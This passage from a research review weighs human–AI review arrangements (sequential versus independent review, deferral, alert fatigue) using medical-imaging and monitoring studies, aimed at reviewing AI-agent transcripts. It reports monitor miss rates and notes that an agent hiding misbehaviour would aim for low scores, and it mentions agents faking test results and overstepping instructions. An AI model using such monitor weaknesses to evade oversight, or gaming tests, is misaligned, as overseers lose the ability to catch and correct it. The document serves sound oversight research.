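*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and to reviewers who give the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. In this model, distrust offsets some of the double-counting. When reviewers ignore overlap, a weak AI makes them worse once overlap passes 50% if they give its evidence full weight, but only above 75% if they give it half weight.

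But distrust also wastes good advice. At an overlap of 50%, the AI alone outperforms a fully trusting reviewer's final decisions when its capability, measured as d′ squared, is more than 1.62 times the human's. If the reviewer gives the AI half weight, that threshold falls to 1.41 times. Telling all reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, would therefore help in some settings and hurt in others.

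Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response, and answered again. Seeing the response raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers paired with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Those paired with Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, reached 79.5%. Llama scored 78.7% alone, and the difference could be due to chance. Both AI models are now old.

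The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so the workers had little evidence to double-count. Kong and colleagues could reject the idea that workers ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't determine how well workers allowed for it.

The researchers also estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. That probably overstates how unreasonable the workers were. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence by how often the model got each question right in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw the model's response but not that record, so they couldn't tell which questions it nearly always answered correctly.

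### What a reviewer can see and a rule cannot

A reviewer who weighs evidence correctly does at least as well, on average, after seeing the AI's verdict, because they can always ignore it. Few reviewers know enough about how their errors overlap with the AI's to weigh its verdict perfectly, but synergy doesn't require them to. If the reviewer always keeps an answer that they and the AI both reached, synergy requires only the two kinds of correction that Campagner and colleagues describe.

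Sequential review also gives the human information that a fixed rule lacks. The no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues covers rules that use only each side's stated probability, but a reviewer can go back to the case and find out why the two disagree. If a monitor flags an agent for deleting files and the transcript shows that the user asked it to, the reviewer can dismiss the flag however reliable the monitor usually is. Or the monitor may point to a command that the reviewer skimmed past, which is much easier to check than to find. In independent review, a rule would receive only one yes and one no in either case.

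The ChatBench data give some support to this argument. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement between a worker and the AI using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%, and the rule was 2.6 points more accurate overall. With Llama, the workers were 1.4 points more accurate than the rule, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

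The rule used the answer key to set its figure for the AI's accuracy on each question, an advantage nobody would have in real use. The workers' result with Llama is therefore more impressive than it looks, and a practical rule would probably gain less than 2.6 points with GPT-4o.

A monitor that points to a suspicious passage gives the reviewer more to check than one that returns only a score. But Campagner and colleagues warn that an AI's explanations can persuade people to accept its mistakes. They suggest telling reviewers how reliable the AI is on the kind of case they are reviewing, or offering an alternative reading of the evidence. They also suggest having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, as the clinicians in all seven studies did.

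## Do experiments favour independent review or review with the AI's output in view?

Researchers have tested sequential review far more often than independent review. Nearly all of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected used sequential review. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023 and provide 370 comparisons of a human-AI team with the human alone and the AI alone.

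Vaccaro and colleagues report each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than humans alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams outscored the human by 0.46 when the human alone was better than the AI, but scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI alone was better.

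This fits the clinical studies in which doctors mostly kept their first answer. Keeping it does little harm if the doctor is usually right, but a lot if the AI is. AI has improved greatly since June 2023 and probably outperforms people on more tasks now, so repeating the same experiments might well give a worse average.

Teams also did worse when people chose between fixed options (−0.27) than when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, which could be due to chance). A reviewer who flags or clears a transcript is choosing between fixed options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Teams may not even do better than people alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians who saw a language model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than physicians without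 advice, but the confidence interval (−1.8 to 11.8) included zero.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Vaccaro and colleagues' collection of experiments and argues that they gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and was never told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave that feedback. With it, human–AI teams did slightly better than the human or AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). Both figures are compatible with zero, and the difference between them is too, though only narrowly.

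Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI explained its output. In those cases, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. That makes sense, since people can only learn which explanations to distrust if they find out which ones were wrong. But the 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too.

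Reviewers of AI transcripts probably get little feedback, because usually nobody finds out that a flag they dismissed was correct. Planted attacks could help, since whoever planted them can tell the reviewers what they missed.

### Radiologists with and without the AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Each reading came with an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The averaged opinion of five chest specialists served as the right answer.

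The AI had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random target case above a random harmless one. Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it and slowed them down by 4%, but did not make them more accurate on average. But seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

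The AI's prediction helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log odds of final estimate = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log odds of own estimate

An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If that evidence is all new, the chance should rise to 63%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to about 40%. This discount is close to the one the ChatBench workers applied.

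The radiologists also ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, which can push their estimates in the wrong direction. If a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI gives a 30% chance of it, that prediction on its own is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has seen the same shadow on the X-ray may already think the condition quite likely, and the AI's 30% prediction should then make them less sure. In the experiment, radiologists who saw predictions between 20% and 60% raised their estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

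Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, depending on what the AI predicts. If missing a condition is harmful enough, radiologists would handle about half the cases, mostly unaided. If radiologists could learn to weigh the AI's predictions correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists who see them.

These options leave out a formula that combines the AI's prediction with a radiologist's separate estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that such a formula could achieve an AUC of 0.88. Under the Gaussian model, that corresponds to a detection rate of about 51% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 43% for the AI alone. They fitted the formula to the same readings they scored it on, but this should inflate the result only slightly because the formula is so simple. A bigger worry, which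 they leave to future work, is that radiologists might answer differently if they knew a formula would adjust their answers, for example by exaggerating an opinion they expect it to discount.

Seeing the AI's prediction may also lead people to make less use of what only they know. According to the working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, clinical history normally helps radiologists most in the cases where it is most valuable, but this relationship reverses when they see an AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on average, history helped about as much with the prediction as without it. These findings can both be true if the AI distracts radiologists from the history mainly in the cases where they need it.

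### Does it help to answer first?

An organisation can ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave a provisional answer, which they could change after seeing the AI's output.

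Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the shares were 25% and 40%. Radiologists could also see the AI's stated confidence, but the flag seems to have influenced them beyond that.

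Participants who answered before seeing the AI's output made almost no use of it, so their final answers were close to what they would have reported without it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with it.

Accuracy was 91% for the group that saw the AI from the start, 90% for the group that answered first and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, but d′, calculated from the published detection and false-alarm rates, gives the same order, at roughly 2.4, 2.3 and 2.5. The experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two groups. Answering first did not measurably slow people down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

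*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

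When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The three designs that made people pause raised this to 27%. These designs did not differ significantly from each other, so answering first showed no special advantage over other ways of slowing people down. Workers without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so pausing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

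Over all questions, workers found the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate advice and 57% with a pause. People without AI found it 42% of the time, and always copying the AI would have scored 75%. Workers thought the designs with a pause were more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they did worst when the AI was wrong.

The overall scores barely differ because a pause also makes people reject some good advice. The table shows how often people were right in each experiment. The figures for Fogliato and colleagues cover the findings on which experts usually agree. The figures for correct advice in Buçinca and colleagues are calculated from their published averages.

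| Experiment | AI right, output shown at once | AI right, answer first or pause | AI wrong, output shown at once | AI wrong, answer first or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 72% | 67% | 8% | 27% |

In the meal experiment, a pause lowered accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. A pause therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 5/(5 + 19), or 21%, of the time. For the X-rays, the threshold is about a third, but this estimate rests on small and uncertain differences.

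Few organisations would use a monitor that was wrong so often overall. But if they mainly want to avoid misses, the relevant error rate is the one on target cases, which can be much higher. The monitor in the first section classifies about 95% of all transcripts correctly but misses 20% of the harmful ones. On these figures, asking reviewers to answer before seeing the monitor's output could raise the detection rate while lowering overall accuracy.

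### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias means following an automated verdict when one's unaided judgment would have been right. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which presumably built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

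The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did so 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. That group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

These drops overstate automation bias. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study compares their accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions but doesn't measure how often they would have been right without any. Over the last 40 mammograms, the figures work out to about 62% correct for the least experienced radiologists and 71% for the most experienced, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures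 directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

Dratsch suggests telling radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. However, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference across Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan clean 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated these scans clean 63% of the time both with and without it. With so few readers, one or two unusually sceptical experts could account for the difference.

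Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues measured automation bias more directly, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less intently.

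Automation bias may not explain the whole drop, because readers also raised fewer false alarms with the AI. On 14 harmless mammograms where the AI wrongly marked something, the median false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%. If readers had simply followed the AI, the rate would have risen. They may have become more cautious about flagging anything in the second round, or the AI's low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35% or less, and the number of readers who wrongly flagged the mammogram fell from six to two.

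### Combining separate answers by rule

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled separate answers from physicians and language models. They took 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 physicians' lists of possible diagnoses from an online platform, then had five language models diagnose the same cases. Each physician or model ranked up to five diagnoses by likelihood.

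A diagnosis scored 1 if it was first on a list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on the accuracy of the model or physician who listed it. Suppose a model with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a physician with a weight of 0.8 lists only the clot. The clot scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and pneumonia scores 1, so the pair's answer is the clot.

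Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding one physician's answer improved all five. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off 49% of their lists, and each model left it off between 34% and 54% of its lists. When a model missed the diagnosis, a physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. These figures imply an error correlation (φ) of about 0.3, meaning that physicians and models tended to miss the same cases.

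Pooling works despite this correlation partly because a diagnosis can be wrong in so many ways. The medical dictionary that Zöller and colleagues used to match the answers contains more than 83,000 disorders. When a physician and a model are both wrong, they will often name different disorders, while correct answers match and add up. This advantage is lost when a reviewer and a monitor only label cases "harmful" or "harmless", because two wrong labels on the same case are always identical. An organisation might recover some of it by having both name the suspicious action.

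The gains may also be smaller in practice. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound on what clinics could expect. All five models are now old, and the best of them gained the least from adding physicians.

Berger and colleagues go further, calling synergy well documented for statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgments. The experiments with noisy photographs and neuroscience abstracts support this only for humans and AI of similar ability.

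### Comparisons on the same cases

None of these experiments tests both arrangements in full on the same cases, and such comparisons appear to be very rare. Three sets of results come close.

Agarwal and colleagues' data favour independent review. A formula that combined the separate judgments of radiologists and the AI beat the AI alone, while showing radiologists the AI's prediction gave them no benefit on average. The ChatBench simulation had mixed results. A rule for combining separate answers beat the workers with GPT-4o but not with Llama.

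The mammograms from Chen's experiment allow a rough comparison with the either-rule, which flags a case if the human or the AI does. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the either-rule would have detected the roughly 71% that readers found unaided, while readers who could see the AI's output found 39%. But if every mark counted as a flag, the either-rule would also have flagged all 14 of the harmless mammograms that the AI marked, while readers who saw the marks flagged 61% of them. The either-rule is therefore better only for a clinic that can handle the extra false alarms.

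These results lean towards independent review, especially for finding what a strong AI misses. Experiments with sequential review show losses on average, while studies that pool separate answers show gains, but the arrangement may not explain all of this difference because the studies differ in other ways too. Yáñez and colleagues, for instance, deliberately chose models close to human ability, and sequential review does badly mainly when the AI is much better than the human.

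The rules also had the benefit of feedback, which the people lacked. Zöller and colleagues set the rules' weights using the correct answers to about 400 cases, whereas the typical participant in a sequential experiment saw about 30 cases and no correct answers. Some of the apparent benefit of keeping judgments separate may therefore come from feedback, which an organisation could also give its reviewers.

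A fairer experiment would give the rule and the reviewers the same practice cases with answers. One group of reviewers would answer, see the AI's output and answer again, and another would see the output from the start. Researchers could then apply the rule to the first group's initial answers and compare its results with both groups' final answers at the same false-alarm rate. The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Detecting a four-point gain takes roughly 500 to 1,000 target cases, or somewhat fewer if several reviewers judge each one, but Fogliato and colleagues' X-rays contained 91 findings and Chen's mammograms 40 cancers.

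## When should the AI choose which cases a human sees?

Independent review needs a person to judge every case, which is feasible for sixty mammograms but not for a million transcripts. When there are too many cases for reviewers to read, the AI usually chooses which ones they see. It can send them the cases it flags or the cases it classifies with low confidence.

### Checking the AI's flags

Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are harmful. The AI detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags about 1,090 transcripts. A reviewer reads them all and confirms 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

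| | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| After review | 72 | 50 | 59% |

The share in the last column is called precision. Review raises it from 8% to 59%, but detection falls from 90% to 72%. The reviewer never sees the 10 harmful transcripts that the AI missed, and dismisses 18 of the 90 it caught.

The AI and reviewer together may still detect more than the AI alone. If the organisation can follow up only 50 false alarms, the AI alone needs a much stricter threshold and, assuming its scores follow a bell curve, would detect about 68%. The reviewer therefore adds 3 or 4 percentage points, but only because screening out false alarms lets the AI use a lower threshold.

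Lowering the threshold further can make the pair detect less than the AI alone would with the same number of false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the AI detects 98% of harmful transcripts and raises about 10,100 flags. If the reviewer is as accurate as before, they confirm 78 harmful transcripts (78% of the total) and 500 harmless ones. The AI alone would detect 86% at 500 false alarms. Because this reviewer dismisses a fifth of true flags, the pair can't detect more than 80% at any threshold. A reviewer who confirmed 95% of true flags would bring detection to 93%.

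### Sampling the cases the AI did not flag

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but they are unlikely to find the 10 misses that way. A sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including even one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 259,000.

Finding nothing in the sample is also weak evidence that the monitor works. If reviewers read 1,000 transcripts and none is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3 in 1,000. Up to 3,000 harmful transcripts could then remain among the unflagged ones, and if that many did, the AI's detection rate would be 3% instead of 90%. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 transcripts and find none harmful to be confident that fewer than 100 remain. This assumes they recognise every harmful transcript they read.

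A small sample is useful for finding common problems that the monitor doesn't recognise. Suppose agents have started faking test results in 0.5% of transcripts, and the monitor treats this as normal. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five such transcripts, and almost certainly at least one.

Reading the transcripts that scored just below the threshold would find more of the misses. In the bell-curve model, 8 of the 10 misses are among the next 9,000 or so transcripts. But this amounts to lowering the threshold, and it can't reveal harmful transcripts that the AI scores as completely ordinary, which a random sample could include.

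### How accurate are real monitors?

Many language models are much worse monitors than the one in this example. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models on 3,010 answers and transcripts, half of which contained misbehaviour such as insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, or cheating on a task. They tried a simple prompt that asked only for a verdict, and another that also asked the monitor to quote its evidence. These are the error rates for four of the models:

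| Monitor | Misses, simple prompt | False alarms, simple prompt | Misses, evidence prompt | False alarms, evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence made all four miss less, but only Qwen got better at telling misbehaviour from harmless behaviour. The other three also raised many more false alarms, and their d′ fell slightly (from about 1.4 to 1.3 for Gemini), so the prompt mostly lowered their threshold for flagging.

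With a false-alarm rate of 36%, Gemini would flag about 360,000 of a million transcripts. If its threshold could be tightened to lower that rate to 0.1%, a d′ of 1.4 would give a detection rate of only about 5%.

The benchmark may make monitors look worse than they are. It labels some answers "benign" only because human raters preferred them to one alternative, so a few of the false alarms may be correct detections. The four models are also old, and some of the other models tested raised far fewer false alarms.

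Training a monitor on known misbehaviour can make it miss other kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to spot insecure code, and its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero. After this training, the model missed 86% of cases of cheating on coding tasks.

Newer figures come from auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which classifiers approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic describes it as a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. According to the website gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that the first of the system's two stages wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

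Here a second AI stage does the reviewer's job, with the same trade-off. The second stage seems worth having, since the bell-curve model implies that the first stage alone would miss about 41% if it were tightened to a 0.4% false-alarm rate. But with only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The miss rate can also be much higher on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage the agent could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 20% of the harmless ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 142 harmful actions never reached the third tier of checks, and that auto mode missed 70% of those that did. Another AI model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, so the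 exact figures are uncertain.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

In the other approach, the AI decides the easy cases, whether harmful or harmless, and sends the rest to a person. Researchers call this "learning to defer" when they train the AI to choose which cases to hand over.

To maximise accuracy, an AI should hand a case to a human expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Being unsure is therefore not enough reason for the AI to defer. An AI that is 70% sure of its answer should defer to an expert who gets 80% of such cases right, but keep the case if the expert gets only 60% right.

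They train a single model to do both jobs by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. For each training case, the model's loss is

−log(probability given to the true answer) − [expert was right] × log(probability given to "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, so the model gains from deferring only where the expert tends to be right. In the example with the 80% expert, the ideal model assigns probabilities of 0.7/1.8 and 0.3/1.8 to its two possible answers and 0.8/1.8 to "defer". "Defer" has the highest probability, so the expert gets the case.

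A simpler method is to train the AI alone, estimate how often it and the expert are right on each kind of case, and give each case to whichever is right more often. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the AI's limited capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on one group of cases, and the AI can only separate the two answers with a straight line. An AI trained on all the cases draws a line that works for neither group, whereas training it together with the deferral rule lets it concentrate on the group that the expert won't handle.

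Accuracy is the wrong goal when targets are rare. Suppose each transcript has a 2% chance of being harmful. If the AI clears all such transcripts, it will be right 98% of the time but miss every harmful one. A reviewer who detects 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will be right about 95% of the time. A rule that maximizes accuracy would therefore leave these transcripts to the AI.

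The answer changes if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss, measured in false alarms, is then 2 for clearing the transcript, 0.98 for flagging it without review, and 0.45 plus reading time for sending it to the reviewer. The general version of Mozannar and Sontag's method allows for losses like these.

### Deferral in medical screening

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial AI, so researchers at Google and elsewhere built CoDoC, which needs only the AI's score (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). From past cases with known outcomes, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better, given how much weight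 the clinic puts on misses and false alarms. Because there are few confirmed cancers, it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores.

They simulated the system on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer:

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 7.2% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to detect more | 72.6% | 8.2% |
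| CoDoC with first reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 3.5% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 3.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 3.1% |

In the third row, the detection rate is 7.7 points higher than the AI's, but the false-alarm rate is also 2.1 points higher. Dvijotham and colleagues treat the two false-alarm rates as comparable because their test allowed a difference of up to five points. In the bell-curve model, the AI alone would detect about 70% if its threshold were lowered to give the same 8.2% false-alarm rate, so the gain would be 2 or 3 points.

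The results in the fourth and last rows are more convincing. With the first reader, CoDoC detected almost as many cancers as the AI alone, with little more than half the false alarms. With two readers, it did slightly better than the readers on both measures and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 points, but brought no significant improvement for the two strongest. To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. It still barely improved on the AI.

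All five systems were better overall than the radiologists, but sending cases to radiologists can still help if they are better on those cases. For the two strongest systems, there was apparently no range of scores where the radiologists were meaningfully better. Radiologists might still have caught some of those systems' errors, but the score alone couldn't show which cases to send them.

Confident mistakes cause the same problem. If the AI gives a harmful transcript the same very low score as thousands of harmless ones, a rule based on the score must treat them alike. If misses and false alarms are weighted as in the earlier example, sending these transcripts to the reviewer is worthwhile only if at least one in about 1,600 is harmful, even ignoring the reviewer's time. Below that rate, the false alarms outweigh the misses, so an ideal rule would leave the harmful transcript unread. An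 agent hiding its misbehaviour would aim for a score this low.

### People behave differently when an AI chooses their cases

The CoDoC results come from clinicians who read the images in their normal work. They might have performed differently if an AI had sent them only the difficult cases.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that an AI had found hard to classify. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the AI's output. Telling them only that the AI had deferred to them raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because it made them concentrate harder.

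Showing people only the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average than showing them no information. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The researchers point out that people already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so its prediction could change more of their answers when it was wrong. They chose photographs on which the AI was right half the time, which makes its advice look worse than it would in practice. They also don't expect the same pattern in every task.

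The experiment raises doubts about whether deferral was worthwhile here. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. People who did not see its prediction would be right on about 60% of them, after adjusting the results to the same mix of right and wrong predictions. The gain estimated from volunteers' past labels was much larger, but those volunteers had labelled the photographs under different conditions, and their consensus also served as the right answer.

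### Rare targets and too many alerts

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them, while their d′ does not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average. If the reviewer in the first example became cautious enough to confirm only 60% of true flags, with the same d′ they would confirm about 1.3% of false ones.

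Reviewing flagged transcripts should be easier than reviewing random ones, because 8% of flagged transcripts are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all transcripts. But lowering the AI's threshold until it flags 1% of harmless transcripts would reduce the harmful share of flags to about 1%, and reviewers might then dismiss more of the harmful transcripts it flags.

Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every case, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that no target was present. Reviewers may learn from feedback when to trust the AI, but they may also come to expect fewer targets.

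Planting known targets among the real cases can counteract this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the other Ts without noticeably more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones, which is another reason to plant several kinds of attack.

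People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter shifts may help as much as planted targets.

Reviewers can also stop responding properly because they get too many alerts, which is called alert fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that when reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. The table returns to the million transcripts, with made-up figures for how often the reviewer confirms a true flag:

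| False flags | Share of flags that are harmful | AI detects | Reviewer confirms | Pair detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 74% | 90% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 98% | 60% | 59% |

The AI detects the most at the lowest threshold, but the AI and reviewers together do best at the middle one. An organisation would have to measure how its reviewers perform at several alert volumes to find its own best threshold.

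Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians who received more than a million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the number of patients they saw made no difference, and they did not gradually start ignoring new kinds of reminder. Ignoring a reminder can be the right decision, so lower acceptance doesn't prove that care got worse.

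In an Anthropic test of Claude Code, people asked to approve commands blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 89%, according to the website Hyrax. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but the low rate at the start suggests that many people were already approving commands without checking them, which fewer prompts alone probably wouldn't fix.

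## What do breast-screening programmes show?

Breast-screening programmes provide the best field evidence on combining AI with human reviewers. The cases reviewers look for are rare, since only about one in a hundred women screened has cancer. Many European programmes already have two people read every mammogram, so researchers can compare a human-AI pair with a pair of humans. Many cancers that screening misses come to light within a few years. Researchers have also tried AI at several points in the process, sometimes when women's care depended on the result.

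Field evidence matters because radiologists read mammograms differently in experiments than in routine screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They wrongly flagged 33% of the healthy women without AI and 15% with it, but radiologists had wrongly flagged only 4% when they read the same mammograms in routine screening without AI. They had also caught fewer of the cancers in routine screening, 64% compared with 84% in the experiment without AI.

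### Two readers and an arbitrator

In double reading, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram. If both clear it, the woman returns at the next screening round, two or three years later. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a senior reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. Some programmes also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged.

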